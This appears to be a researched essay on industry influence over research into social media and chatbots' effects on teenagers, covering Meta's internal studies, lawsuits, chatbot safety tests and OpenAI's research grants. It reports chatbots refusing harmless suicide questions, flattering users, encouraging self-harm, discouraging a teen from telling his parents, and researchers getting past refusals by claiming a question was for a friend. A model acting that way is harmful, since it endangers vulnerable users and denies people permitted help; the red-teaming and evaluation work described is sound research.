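The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West contrasted the loose test that Meta's researchers applied to a benefit for well-being with the stricter one applied to possible harm to the 2020 election. Probably nobody intended a double standard. The well-being paper dates from 2010 and the election study from 2024, and the later team included outside academics. According to the journalism site Nieman Lab, that team had fixed its threshold before the study began, and one of its members called the effect "not tiny". Still, a reader who relied on the published conclusions would see benefits accepted on weaker evidence than harms.

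In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several other ways to shape a field's conclusions without falsifying anything. A company can publish results for the measures that worked and withhold them for those that failed. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned certain groups in 2020, but it had risen during that year's protests and might have fallen anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no study Facebook had published on a measure that failed. A company can also fund researchers whose interests already suit it, as the makers of heart drugs did.

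Companies can also change what researchers are measuring. During the election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the papers appeared. It had an obvious public reason to limit such content around an election, but the measures reduced the exposure the study was meant to examine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution.

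A current project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, is to give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask for the specific content those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own staff had found that content close to eating disorder material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Privacy is a real reason to withhold data on content, but without that data a study cannot test whether particular content harms teenagers.

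Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, most of which concern politics and misinformation. They don't count how often companies do these things, and they acknowledge that some failures, such as a faulty data set Meta gave to academics, may have been accidental.

### Industry ties in leading journals

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), the same four researchers, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, then tried to measure how common industry ties are. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for evidence that the author had received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or collaborated with the companies' staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

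| Group | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers that reveal a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with a tie in the public records or the text | 49% |
| Papers that declare no competing interests but have a tie | 42% |
| Academic editors who handled the papers | 34% |
| Reviewers who allowed the journal to name them | 30% |

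Only 21% of the authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. The study concludes that about 80% of the papers had a link to industry through an author, editor or reviewer, based partly on an estimate of anonymous reviewers' ties. This figure is the least certain because it assumes that reviewers who agree to be named resemble those who do not.

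The count of authors' ties is probably too low. The researchers checked editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors. But the definition of a tie is broad, and a grant from Google counts even if the paper is about Twitter. The researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot check how they classified anyone. They also disclosed small links of their own, including conference accommodation paid for by Google or Meta.

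Barnes and Bero had compared the conclusions of reviewers with and without tobacco money, but the 2026 study looked only at the topics of research, not at whether researchers with company ties reach conclusions that favour the companies. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on how platforms work, and about as common in mental health research as in the field overall. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosure in this field is poor, but weak evidence that company money has biased the science on teenagers.

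### Meta's internal research

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked a large collection of the company's internal documents. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that body image was the only one of twelve problems for which more girls said Instagram made things worse than better. The objection was fair, and asking people whether a product has harmed them cannot establish that it did. But the staff's research was more mixed than the account the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had given Congress in March 2021, when he said the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health.

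Four Meta staff members gave Congress more documents in 2025. They alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about these children. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

In a court filing that November, American school districts described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook. After a week, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*. The districts said Meta had then abandoned the work and kept the results to itself, and they quoted an employee who compared this to the conduct of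 the tobacco companies. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He also complained that the allegations rested on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

The Mercury result was probably right, because the published trials found the same thing, but they also found that the effect was small. Meta took part in the election experiments, which reported that people felt better after they stopped using its products. Mercury is therefore much weaker evidence than the papers in which cigarette makers accepted that smoking caused cancer. Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, makes the much stronger claim that Meta's leaders and lawyers hid "mountains of evidence" of harm to children.

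In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that privilege did not protect certain communications between Meta's lawyers and its researchers, applying the same crime-fraud exception that had opened the tobacco files in Minnesota. The city's highest court left the order in place in July 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Meta must give DC docs on instructions to researchers about reporting findings*). The order covers four documents on how researchers should report findings after the lawsuits over children had begun. The appeals court decided only that Meta had no "clear and indisputable" right to have the order cancelled (Law360, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*), so its ruling does not establish that Meta concealed a harm.

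Lawyers for an honest company may also tell staff to write carefully during a lawsuit. But once lawyers influence what researchers record, the company's files become poor evidence of what it knew, and the absence of a damaging memo means even less than usual.

### The "Haidt assignment"

More documents became public in late October 2026 in the federal litigation in California, including notes of a meeting on 8 March 2023, a year before Haidt's book appeared. Under the heading "Haidt assignment", the notes record Curtiss Cobb, a vice-president of research, as asking, "how do we get the academic community to disavow Haidt?" Beneath it somebody wrote, "can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" The notes also discuss persuading reporters that Haidt was not credible, and getting "Gellman to write a take-down piece", apparently a reference to the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman.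 Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* also reports that Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health.

O'Connor, quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, writes that Meta copied lawyers into risky correspondence to claim privilege over it, and that the judge did not accept the claim. Meta's website addresses the use of its internal documents in general, saying that plaintiffs' lawyers select "snippets of conversations" to give a misleading picture and that the company stands by its record on teenagers' safety.

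The notes are strong evidence of intent to attack a researcher, because the participants discussed Haidt's reputation and how to provoke his colleagues. The notes are weaker evidence about Meta as a whole. Auerbach points out that the participants were on a research team and were not top executives, and the plan may never have gone beyond the meeting notes.

In *We interrupt our usual programming* (2026), Gelman writes that nobody at Facebook or Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt, and calls the plan "absolutely horrible". He also lists the money he received from Facebook, including $25,000 for his research in 2016 and support for a doctoral student in 2020, neither of which was related to teenagers. The 2026 study found that many papers lacked this kind of disclosure.

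Odgers was angrier, because an article in *The Times* of London had linked the meeting notes with academics who criticised Haidt. She says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says about it. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes, and points out that the article never claimed Meta had paid her, although it made her criticism look suspicious. The technology scholar danah boyd made a similar protest in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), saying that many scholars who disagree with Haidt had known nothing of the plan.

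The words "can't co-opt them" suggest that the people at the meeting thought they could not win academics over. They hoped instead that sincere critics would make the company's case unpaid. Such a plan would leave no grant or contract to disclose, so disclosure rules would not reveal it. The plan is not evidence for or against the critics' views, just as the Tobacco Institute's interest in Fisher's hypothesis did not make that hypothesis false. Exposure of the plan caused part of the harm to the debate, because people now dismiss Odgers's arguments by pointing to Meta.

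### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury gave the first verdict on an individual's claim that social media had injured her. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her about $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The case focused on design features such as endless feeds because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

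Under California law, the jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology site Techdirt and are hostile to these lawsuits, stress that she had suffered serious trauma at home. The companies could still have been liable even if that trauma was an important cause of her illness.

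The verdict therefore settled specific causation for one person, by the civil standard of proof. To reach it, the jurors must have believed that the apps can cause such harm, but they were choosing between rival experts. Their finding does not bind other courts, show how many teenagers have been harmed, or settle the science. Some juries found against the maker of Bendectin when studies already suggested that the drug did not cause birth defects.

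### The settlement with the states

In a larger case that followed, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in California, and each side accused the other of hiding evidence. Meta asked the judge to exclude the witness Arturo Bejar, who had testified against it at three earlier trials, saying that he had destroyed records by using self-deleting messages (MLex, *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony*, 2026). On 18 August the states' lawyers accused Meta of covering up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026).

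Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for $1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing. Meta's changes for users under 18 include a two-hour daily limit, a block on the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., muted notifications during school hours and stricter age checks (Ecarma, 2026, *Meta pays up*). Meta must pay 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar controls (Ingram, 2026, *That $18-billion Facebook case is based mostly on vibes*).

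Wolfe (2026), in *Haidt's Moment*, asks whether the settlement means Haidt was right. It does not show whether he was, because it ended the states' case before any court ruled on causation. The states had also accused Meta of misleading the public and violating children's privacy, and they could have won on those claims without proving that Instagram causes depression. Silicone implant makers also settled claims over diseases that later studies did not link to the implants. Meta's share price rose 1% on the news, so investors had evidently feared a worse outcome. The rise added about $14 billion to Meta's value, by the figures in *Little Tobacco Moment* (Galloway, 2026).

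The new limits could produce better evidence than the lawsuits did. They apply to nearly all American teenagers at once, so groups of friends will cut back together, which could not happen in trials where individuals quit on their own. Researchers could compare the same teenagers before and after the limits, or with teenagers in countries without them. They would need Meta's records of how much each teenager had used the apps.

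## What is known about chatbots and harm to minors

Researchers have studied social media and teenagers for well over a decade, but they have had much less time to study chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most studies of teenagers who use chatbots date from 2025 and 2026.

These studies show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to users who present themselves as minors. Such replies, or a long emotional reliance on a chatbot, have probably left some vulnerable young people worse off, though this has not been proved. Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised, lowered or had no effect on the number of teenagers who become mentally ill or die by suicide. The evidence is uneven because anyone can test a chatbot's replies in a few weeks, but measuring its effect on teenagers' health means following thousands of them for years.

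### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). A newer survey found that nearly two in three teenagers and slightly younger children used chatbots, and most of them said they did so for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

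Teenagers most often name general-purpose chatbots. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reports that in the Pew survey, 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and 20% Meta AI. General-purpose chatbots can also serve as companions. The paper cites a British survey of 9- to 17-year-olds in which 35% said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a health condition.

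The number of teenagers who use companion chatbots is less clear. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises parents about media, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to the Child Mind Institute. The 72% figure is higher than the share Pew found using chatbots of any kind, so the two surveys probably used different definitions.

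The best figures on how many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. A year earlier, 13.1% had asked, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot. Many users were therefore already struggling, which makes it harder to determine how chatbots affect them.

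### What teenagers say chatbots have told them

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, criminologists who run a research centre on cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 85% of those who had used conversational chatbots did so for entertainment, 60.1% for friendship and 49.2% for emotional support. Nearly half (47.1%) reported at least one of 13 bad experiences, such as feeling manipulated. Some said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm (14.7%) or suicidal thoughts (13.0%), and younger teenagers said so more often than older ones.

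It is unclear which group the percentages describe. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the 47.1% as a share of chatbot users, while the university's press release gives it as both a share of users and a share of all the teenagers surveyed. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, it comes to about 300 people, or 9% of the whole sample.

A survey also depends on what teenagers remember and what they mean by "encouraged". One teenager may be describing a villain in a role-playing story and another a chatbot that agreed that life was hopeless. Some teenagers give joke answers, which can distort the results most for rare and shocking experiences. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers faced more risk online. Joking could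 produce that pattern, but so could boys' greater use of chatbots for every purpose the survey listed.

Even if two-thirds of the reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm were mistaken, the rest would amount to about one user in twenty. The survey did not establish whether any of these teenagers later hurt themselves or had been thinking of it before they used the chatbot.

Recording what young people type avoids the problems of faulty memory and joke answers. A team led by Maheux (2026) did this and found themes of sexuality, romance and violence, especially among younger users. This confirms that children discuss risky subjects with chatbots, but not that the conversations harm them.

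### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can also pose as teenagers and record a chatbot's replies. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published 1,200 replies that ChatGPT had given to three invented 13-year-olds, and classed 638 of them (53%) as harmful, according to Education Week (2025). When ChatGPT refused, the researchers often got an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so these figures are weak evidence about its current products.

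*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the helpline Crisis Text Line, reviews the tests published up to this summer. Newer models respond much better than older ones when a simulated teenager says outright that he wants to die. They do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk. In one test, 30% of the chatbots approved when a girl used a euphemism for ending her life.

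A much larger test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues), followed in November 2026. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers in difficulty, and an AI model played the teenager, following the clinicians' instructions. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, so that the same teenager accepted an offer of help in one version and declined it in another. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models. In half of the conversations, they added an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was between 13 and 17 and that safety came first. Another AI model scored the replies against 22 criteria.

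| What the chatbot failed on | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual limits | 26% | 5% |
| Refusing to help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction helped every model, but it did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Without the instruction, the overall failure rate ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so other companies could evidently do much better. When the simulated teenager kept pressing after a refusal, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

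Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, which let Mock and colleagues see where the replies went wrong. When the reasoning missed the danger, 66% of replies failed. When it noted the danger but did not plan every step the situation called for, 58% failed, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. Models that skipped a step almost always did so because the teenager had already refused help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes other recent research with a similar result, where chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer people to help.

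The 43.3% is easy to misread because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. In the individual conversations where they compared accepting and declining help, about a fifth of the scores without the instruction were failures. Many failures were omissions, such as not asking a follow-up question, and clinicians may disagree about when to ask one. The AI judge agreed only moderately well with clinicians on a small set of replies that both scored. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the finished apps, where companies may add protections. No teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were realistic.

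Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested finished products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each between public chatbots and six simulated users in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots. One of those four, Grok 4.3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 12.0, while the other three averaged about 2.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best, but nearly half of their conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour.

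In both tests the judge was a model from one of the companies under test, so it could have favoured its maker. It probably did not, since Anthropic's model was the judge in the test where OpenAI's scored best without the instruction, and OpenAI's was the judge in the test where Anthropic's had the fewest harmful behaviours.

Different teams, testing different products with different methods and definitions of failure, have found unsafe replies. This is the consistency Hill looked for, and it is why there is no longer serious doubt that chatbots give unsafe replies. The tests don't show how often real teenagers receive them, because the scenarios concentrate on the worst moments of the most troubled users. Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots refused to answer harmless questions about suicide, and one in which only 4% of replies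 contained any proven prevention advice.

### Chatbot use and depression

The largest survey on chatbots and mood covers adults. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed answers from 20,847 Americans in spring 2025. One in ten used AI every day. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than other respondents, after adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors.

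About 26% of the people who did not use AI daily had depression at this level. Odds 29% higher than theirs correspond to a rate of about 31%, so the risk for daily users was roughly 1.2 times that of other people, rather than 1.29 times.

A modest confounder could explain a ratio this small. Suppose chronic loneliness triples the risk of depression, and 35% of daily users are lonely compared with 20% of other people. Cornfield's formula then gives a ratio of 1.7 / 1.4, or 1.21, even if AI has no effect on anyone's mood. Loneliness is a plausible confounder because lonely people have an obvious reason to talk to a chatbot.

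The survey also questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether the depression or the AI use came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other. Personal use was associated with more symptoms while use for work or school was not, but any of the three explanations could explain that difference.

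Perlis and colleagues found no significant association among people aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to teenagers. However, only 214 people in that group used AI daily, so this is weak evidence that no association exists.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Teenagers in distress were turning to AI for escape and company. This is the best evidence so far on the direction of the link, and it favours the companies. However, it is a single study, published in 2024, and it measured dependence on AI in general rather than the effect of months of intimate conversation with a companion chatbot.

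Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence "does not point to direct causation" of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They think it more likely that existing problems lead to heavy use, which then makes those problems worse. If so, heavy chatbot use would be more worrying in a teenager who is already depressed, even though the chatbot did not cause the depression.

### Experiments

The main experiment on chatbot use lasted four weeks and enrolled only adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT every day and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to type to the chatbot or talk to a version with one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

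The trial had no group assigned to go without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using ChatGPT but not show whether people would have been better off without it. The differences between the groups were mostly small. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

People usually quote the result that heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk each day, so this finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomised, and reverse causation is as much a problem here as in the depression survey.

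Shorter experiments give firmer evidence that software can influence people. Nagata and colleagues describe one in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to take responsibility for it. In another, adolescents took more risks in a task when on-screen characters encouraged risk, and fewer when the characters discouraged it. Those characters were not chatbots, and the experiment measured immediate effects. Still, a teenager could plausibly become more likely to carry out a harmful plan if a chatbot approves of it, and less likely if the chatbot discourages it.

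### Evidence of benefit

In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot said it was somewhat or very helpful. Teenagers told researchers working with Hopelab, a US youth mental health organisation, that AI can feel more available and less judgmental than people.

Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If the true share among the millions of people who use companion apps were close to that, the benefit would be very large.

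These reports deserve the same scrutiny as the reports of harm. The students were adults who had chosen to keep using Replika, so the survey missed people who had stopped because it upset them. The study also had no comparison group to show how many students would have recovered anyway. Anyone who accepts the 3% figure at face value should also accept the figure of 14.7% for teenagers who said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

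People may also rate advice as helpful because it agrees with them, according to AJMC. Zuromski and colleagues worry that a comforting chatbot may lead a young person to put off seeking better help. But better help is not always available. Human counsellors who work by text message do reduce distress in the short term, but there is little evidence that even they reduce suicide attempts.

The same people often both praise chatbots and complain about them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier judged relevant to teenagers. The writers described comfort and a safe place to practise difficult conversations, along with dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the sample cannot show how common these experiences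 are.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial, cited by Perlis and colleagues, of a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. The trial's good results do not carry over to general-purpose or companion products, which were not designed as treatment.

### Case reports

Reports of individual cases have drawn most of the public attention. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 people who had suffered a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles whose evidence they could classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied on police or medical records.

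Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors for which the researchers recorded an outcome described a death. That proportion reflects which cases newspapers cover and the researchers' use of "suicide" as a search term, so it can't be used to estimate how often minors who get into trouble with a chatbot die.

Clinicians have also published cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists a series of 38 patients from one large psychiatric service whose notes linked chatbot use to new or worsening symptoms, most often delusions. It also lists a report on three autistic patients, two of them aged 14 and 17, who withdrew from other people as they became attached to chatbots. One of the three died by suicide. The paper's abstract refers to 35 reported instances, but these are publications, including opinion pieces and Chung and colleagues'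 review of the news.

In one of the adult cases, a 26-year-old woman became delusional after nights of intense conversation with a chatbot and recovered in hospital. Her symptoms returned when she went on using it. The case is unusually informative because it resembles Hill's test of removing an exposure and restoring it, but she had also stopped taking her medication, which alone could explain the relapse.

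Doctors first noticed thalidomide's harm through individual cases, so case reports are worth taking seriously as a warning. Chat logs, unlike most case reports, preserve exactly what the product did. Zuromski and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. The logs, the short experiments and the tests together make it likely that chatbots have worsened some crises, but they cannot show how many crises chatbots have worsened or eased.

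### How many deaths would involve chatbot users anyway

To tell whether chatbots cause harm, we have to compare the number of tragedies involving them with the number that would occur if they had no effect. The same was true of the birth defects blamed on Bendectin.

About 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, roughly 7 in every 100,000, according to CDC death records. If chatbots neither caused nor prevented any of these deaths, and teenagers who use chatbots were otherwise like those who do not, the expected number of deaths among users would depend only on how common use is.

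| Group | Share of teenagers | Expected deaths a year with no effect from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot daily (Pew) | 30% | 450 |
| Use a conversational chatbot daily or nearly daily (Hinduja and Patchin) | 11.4% | 170 |
| Use a chatbot at all (Pew) | 64% | 960 |

By Pew's figure, more than one teenager who uses chatbots daily would die by suicide each day in the United States even if chatbots played no part. Almost all of these teenagers would have used a chatbot within a day or two of their deaths, so closeness in time is not evidence that chatbots contributed. There would be more of these coincidences if troubled teenagers use chatbots more than others do, as the Chinese study suggests. If daily users had one and a half times the risk of other teenagers for reasons unrelated to chatbots, they would account for about 590 of the deaths.

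The same arithmetic applies to suicide attempts, which are far more common. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* reports that 20% of US high-school students surveyed in 2023 had seriously considered suicide in the past year and just under 10% had attempted it. Among 100,000 such students, nearly 10,000 would have made an attempt, and nearly 3,000 of those would be daily chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect.

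OpenAI's best-known estimate has the same limitation. In October 2025 the company said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. All Global News describes them more loosely as users who "discuss suicide", and notes that they number more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The estimate shows that many people in danger confide in ChatGPT, which is a strong reason to make its replies safe, but it does not show that ChatGPT put them in danger. It also combines users of all ages, and only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check it.

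Coincidence alone would therefore produce far more cases than the 36 in the news, so those cases cannot establish general causation. But the base rate does not show that chatbots are harmless. If daily use raised a teenager's risk of suicide by a fifth, it would cause about 90 extra deaths a year, an increase of 6%. The number of teenage suicides has changed by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, so national statistics might not reveal the extra deaths. If chatbots prevented 90 deaths a year, that would be just as hard to detect.

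A comparison like Doll and Hill's, between teenagers who had attempted suicide and similar teenagers who had not, could detect either a doubling of the risk from daily chatbot use or an increase of a fifth. If the risk doubled, about 46% of those who had made an attempt would be daily users, compared with 30% of the others, and a study with about 140 teenagers in each group would probably find the difference. If it rose by a fifth, only 34% of those who had made an attempt would be daily users, and the study would need more than 2,000 teenagers in each group. A study of either size would also have to establish who was using chatbots heavily before their troubles began. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their risk of suicide changed.

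## Research money and demands for proof in the chatbot dispute

Studies that could show whether chatbots raise or lower teenagers' risk of suicide need funding and reliable records of who used a chatbot and when. Chatbot companies have offered some of the money and hold nearly all the records. Their lobbyists also advise legislators, who must decide whether to act before the studies exist. Four of the eight markers are relevant to this conduct: steered funding, hidden sponsorship, impossible proof and control of the data.

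### OpenAI's research grants

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Applicants had less than three weeks, and OpenAI's own team chose the winners from more than 1,000 entries, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). If the average grant was $50,000, the money paid for at most 40 projects, or fewer than one entry in 25. Holman and Bruner's model showed that a funder that turns away so many applicants can shape a field without influencing anyone it pays.

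On the application page, OpenAI (2025) suggested nine topics, such as how well a chatbot's safeguards cope with slang and how it should adjust its tone for adolescents. None concerned whether using a chatbot makes people ill, though applicants could propose other subjects. Research on the suggested topics can make a chatbot safer, but its aim is to improve the product on the assumption that people will use it.

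In September 2026 OpenAI announced a larger programme that comes closer to the disputed question. It offers $5 million, in awards of up to $1 million, for research on how AI affects 13- to 17-year-olds (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). The table compares its terms with the conduct of the tobacco industry's research council.

| Term | OpenAI's 2026 grants | Tobacco research council | Does OpenAI's term guard against bias? |
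|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Effects of AI on teenagers' lives and development | Mostly matters other than the health effects of smoking | Yes |
| Who chooses | A panel of internal experts and advisers | An outside scientific board, except that lawyers chose the special projects | No |
| Fit with the funder's plans | Proposals gain from complementing OpenAI's internal research agenda | Lawyers looked for work that would help the defence | No |
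| Product studied | Research on ChatGPT may get preference | Grants went to other suspected causes of lung cancer | Partly |
| Publication | Encouraged but not required | Researchers published nearly 2,600 papers | No |
| Unwelcome findings | Projects should produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI providers | Proposals that accepted the danger of smoking failed | Only if the reviewers apply it |

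The choice of subject matters most, because the tobacco council misled people mainly through the subjects it funded. OpenAI has invited researchers to study the effects of the kind of product it makes.

On paper, OpenAI's panel is less independent than the council's outside board, but the companies' lawyers could bypass even that board. An outside panel would therefore help OpenAI's programme only if the company could not bypass it.

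The preference for studying ChatGPT is partly justified, since teenagers use it more than any other chatbot. But ChatGPT's underlying model did much better than the companion apps in Liao and colleagues' tests. If most of the new studies examine one of the safer products, people may cite reassuring results as though they covered all chatbots, much as doctors applied Porter and Jick's letter about hospital patients to people at home.

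The publication term is the weakest. Every grantee must send OpenAI a final report, but none has to publish, so the company could learn of a harm that the public does not. If every grant is the full $1 million, OpenAI will fund only five projects, and one unpublished result would be a fifth of the evidence. OpenAI could remove most of this risk by listing every funded project and its planned analysis at the start. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical post on a blog with no named author, points out that grantees do not have to register their plans in advance. It also argues that the request for early findings in the first months of 2027 rules out long studies. That argument is less convincing, because OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate" and lets applicants set their own completion dates.

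The criterion on unwelcome findings is rare in a company's grant rules, and critics can hold OpenAI to it. But a company that meant to bury bad results could write the same criterion. The grant agreements that winners must sign matter more. If they let OpenAI review or delay a paper, the criterion will do little to protect unwelcome findings. The Bureau of Mines was also fairly free to report its conclusions until the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them.

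The grants are also too small for some of the most useful research. At most 10% of an award can go to overheads, which leaves about $900,000 for the work. The comparison of 280 teenagers that could detect a doubling of suicide risk would have over $3,000 for each teenager. Detecting a 20% increase would take more than 4,000 teenagers, with less than $225 for each. A reassuring result from the smaller study would therefore leave open the possibility of dozens of extra deaths a year.

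In November 2026 OpenAI gave a further $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, according to its announcement, *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The money is for tools that measure risks and opportunities for children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. These publication terms are better than those OpenAI wrote for its own programme two months earlier, so the company evidently can accept better terms.

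### A coalition that did not name its sponsor

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on chatbots and children co-sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the two organisations then proposed rival ballot measures and merged them in January 2026. The joint measure would have required companies to identify young users and barred them from simulating romantic relationships with children or manipulating them through emotional dependency. Common Sense Media (2026) publicly announced OpenAI's support.

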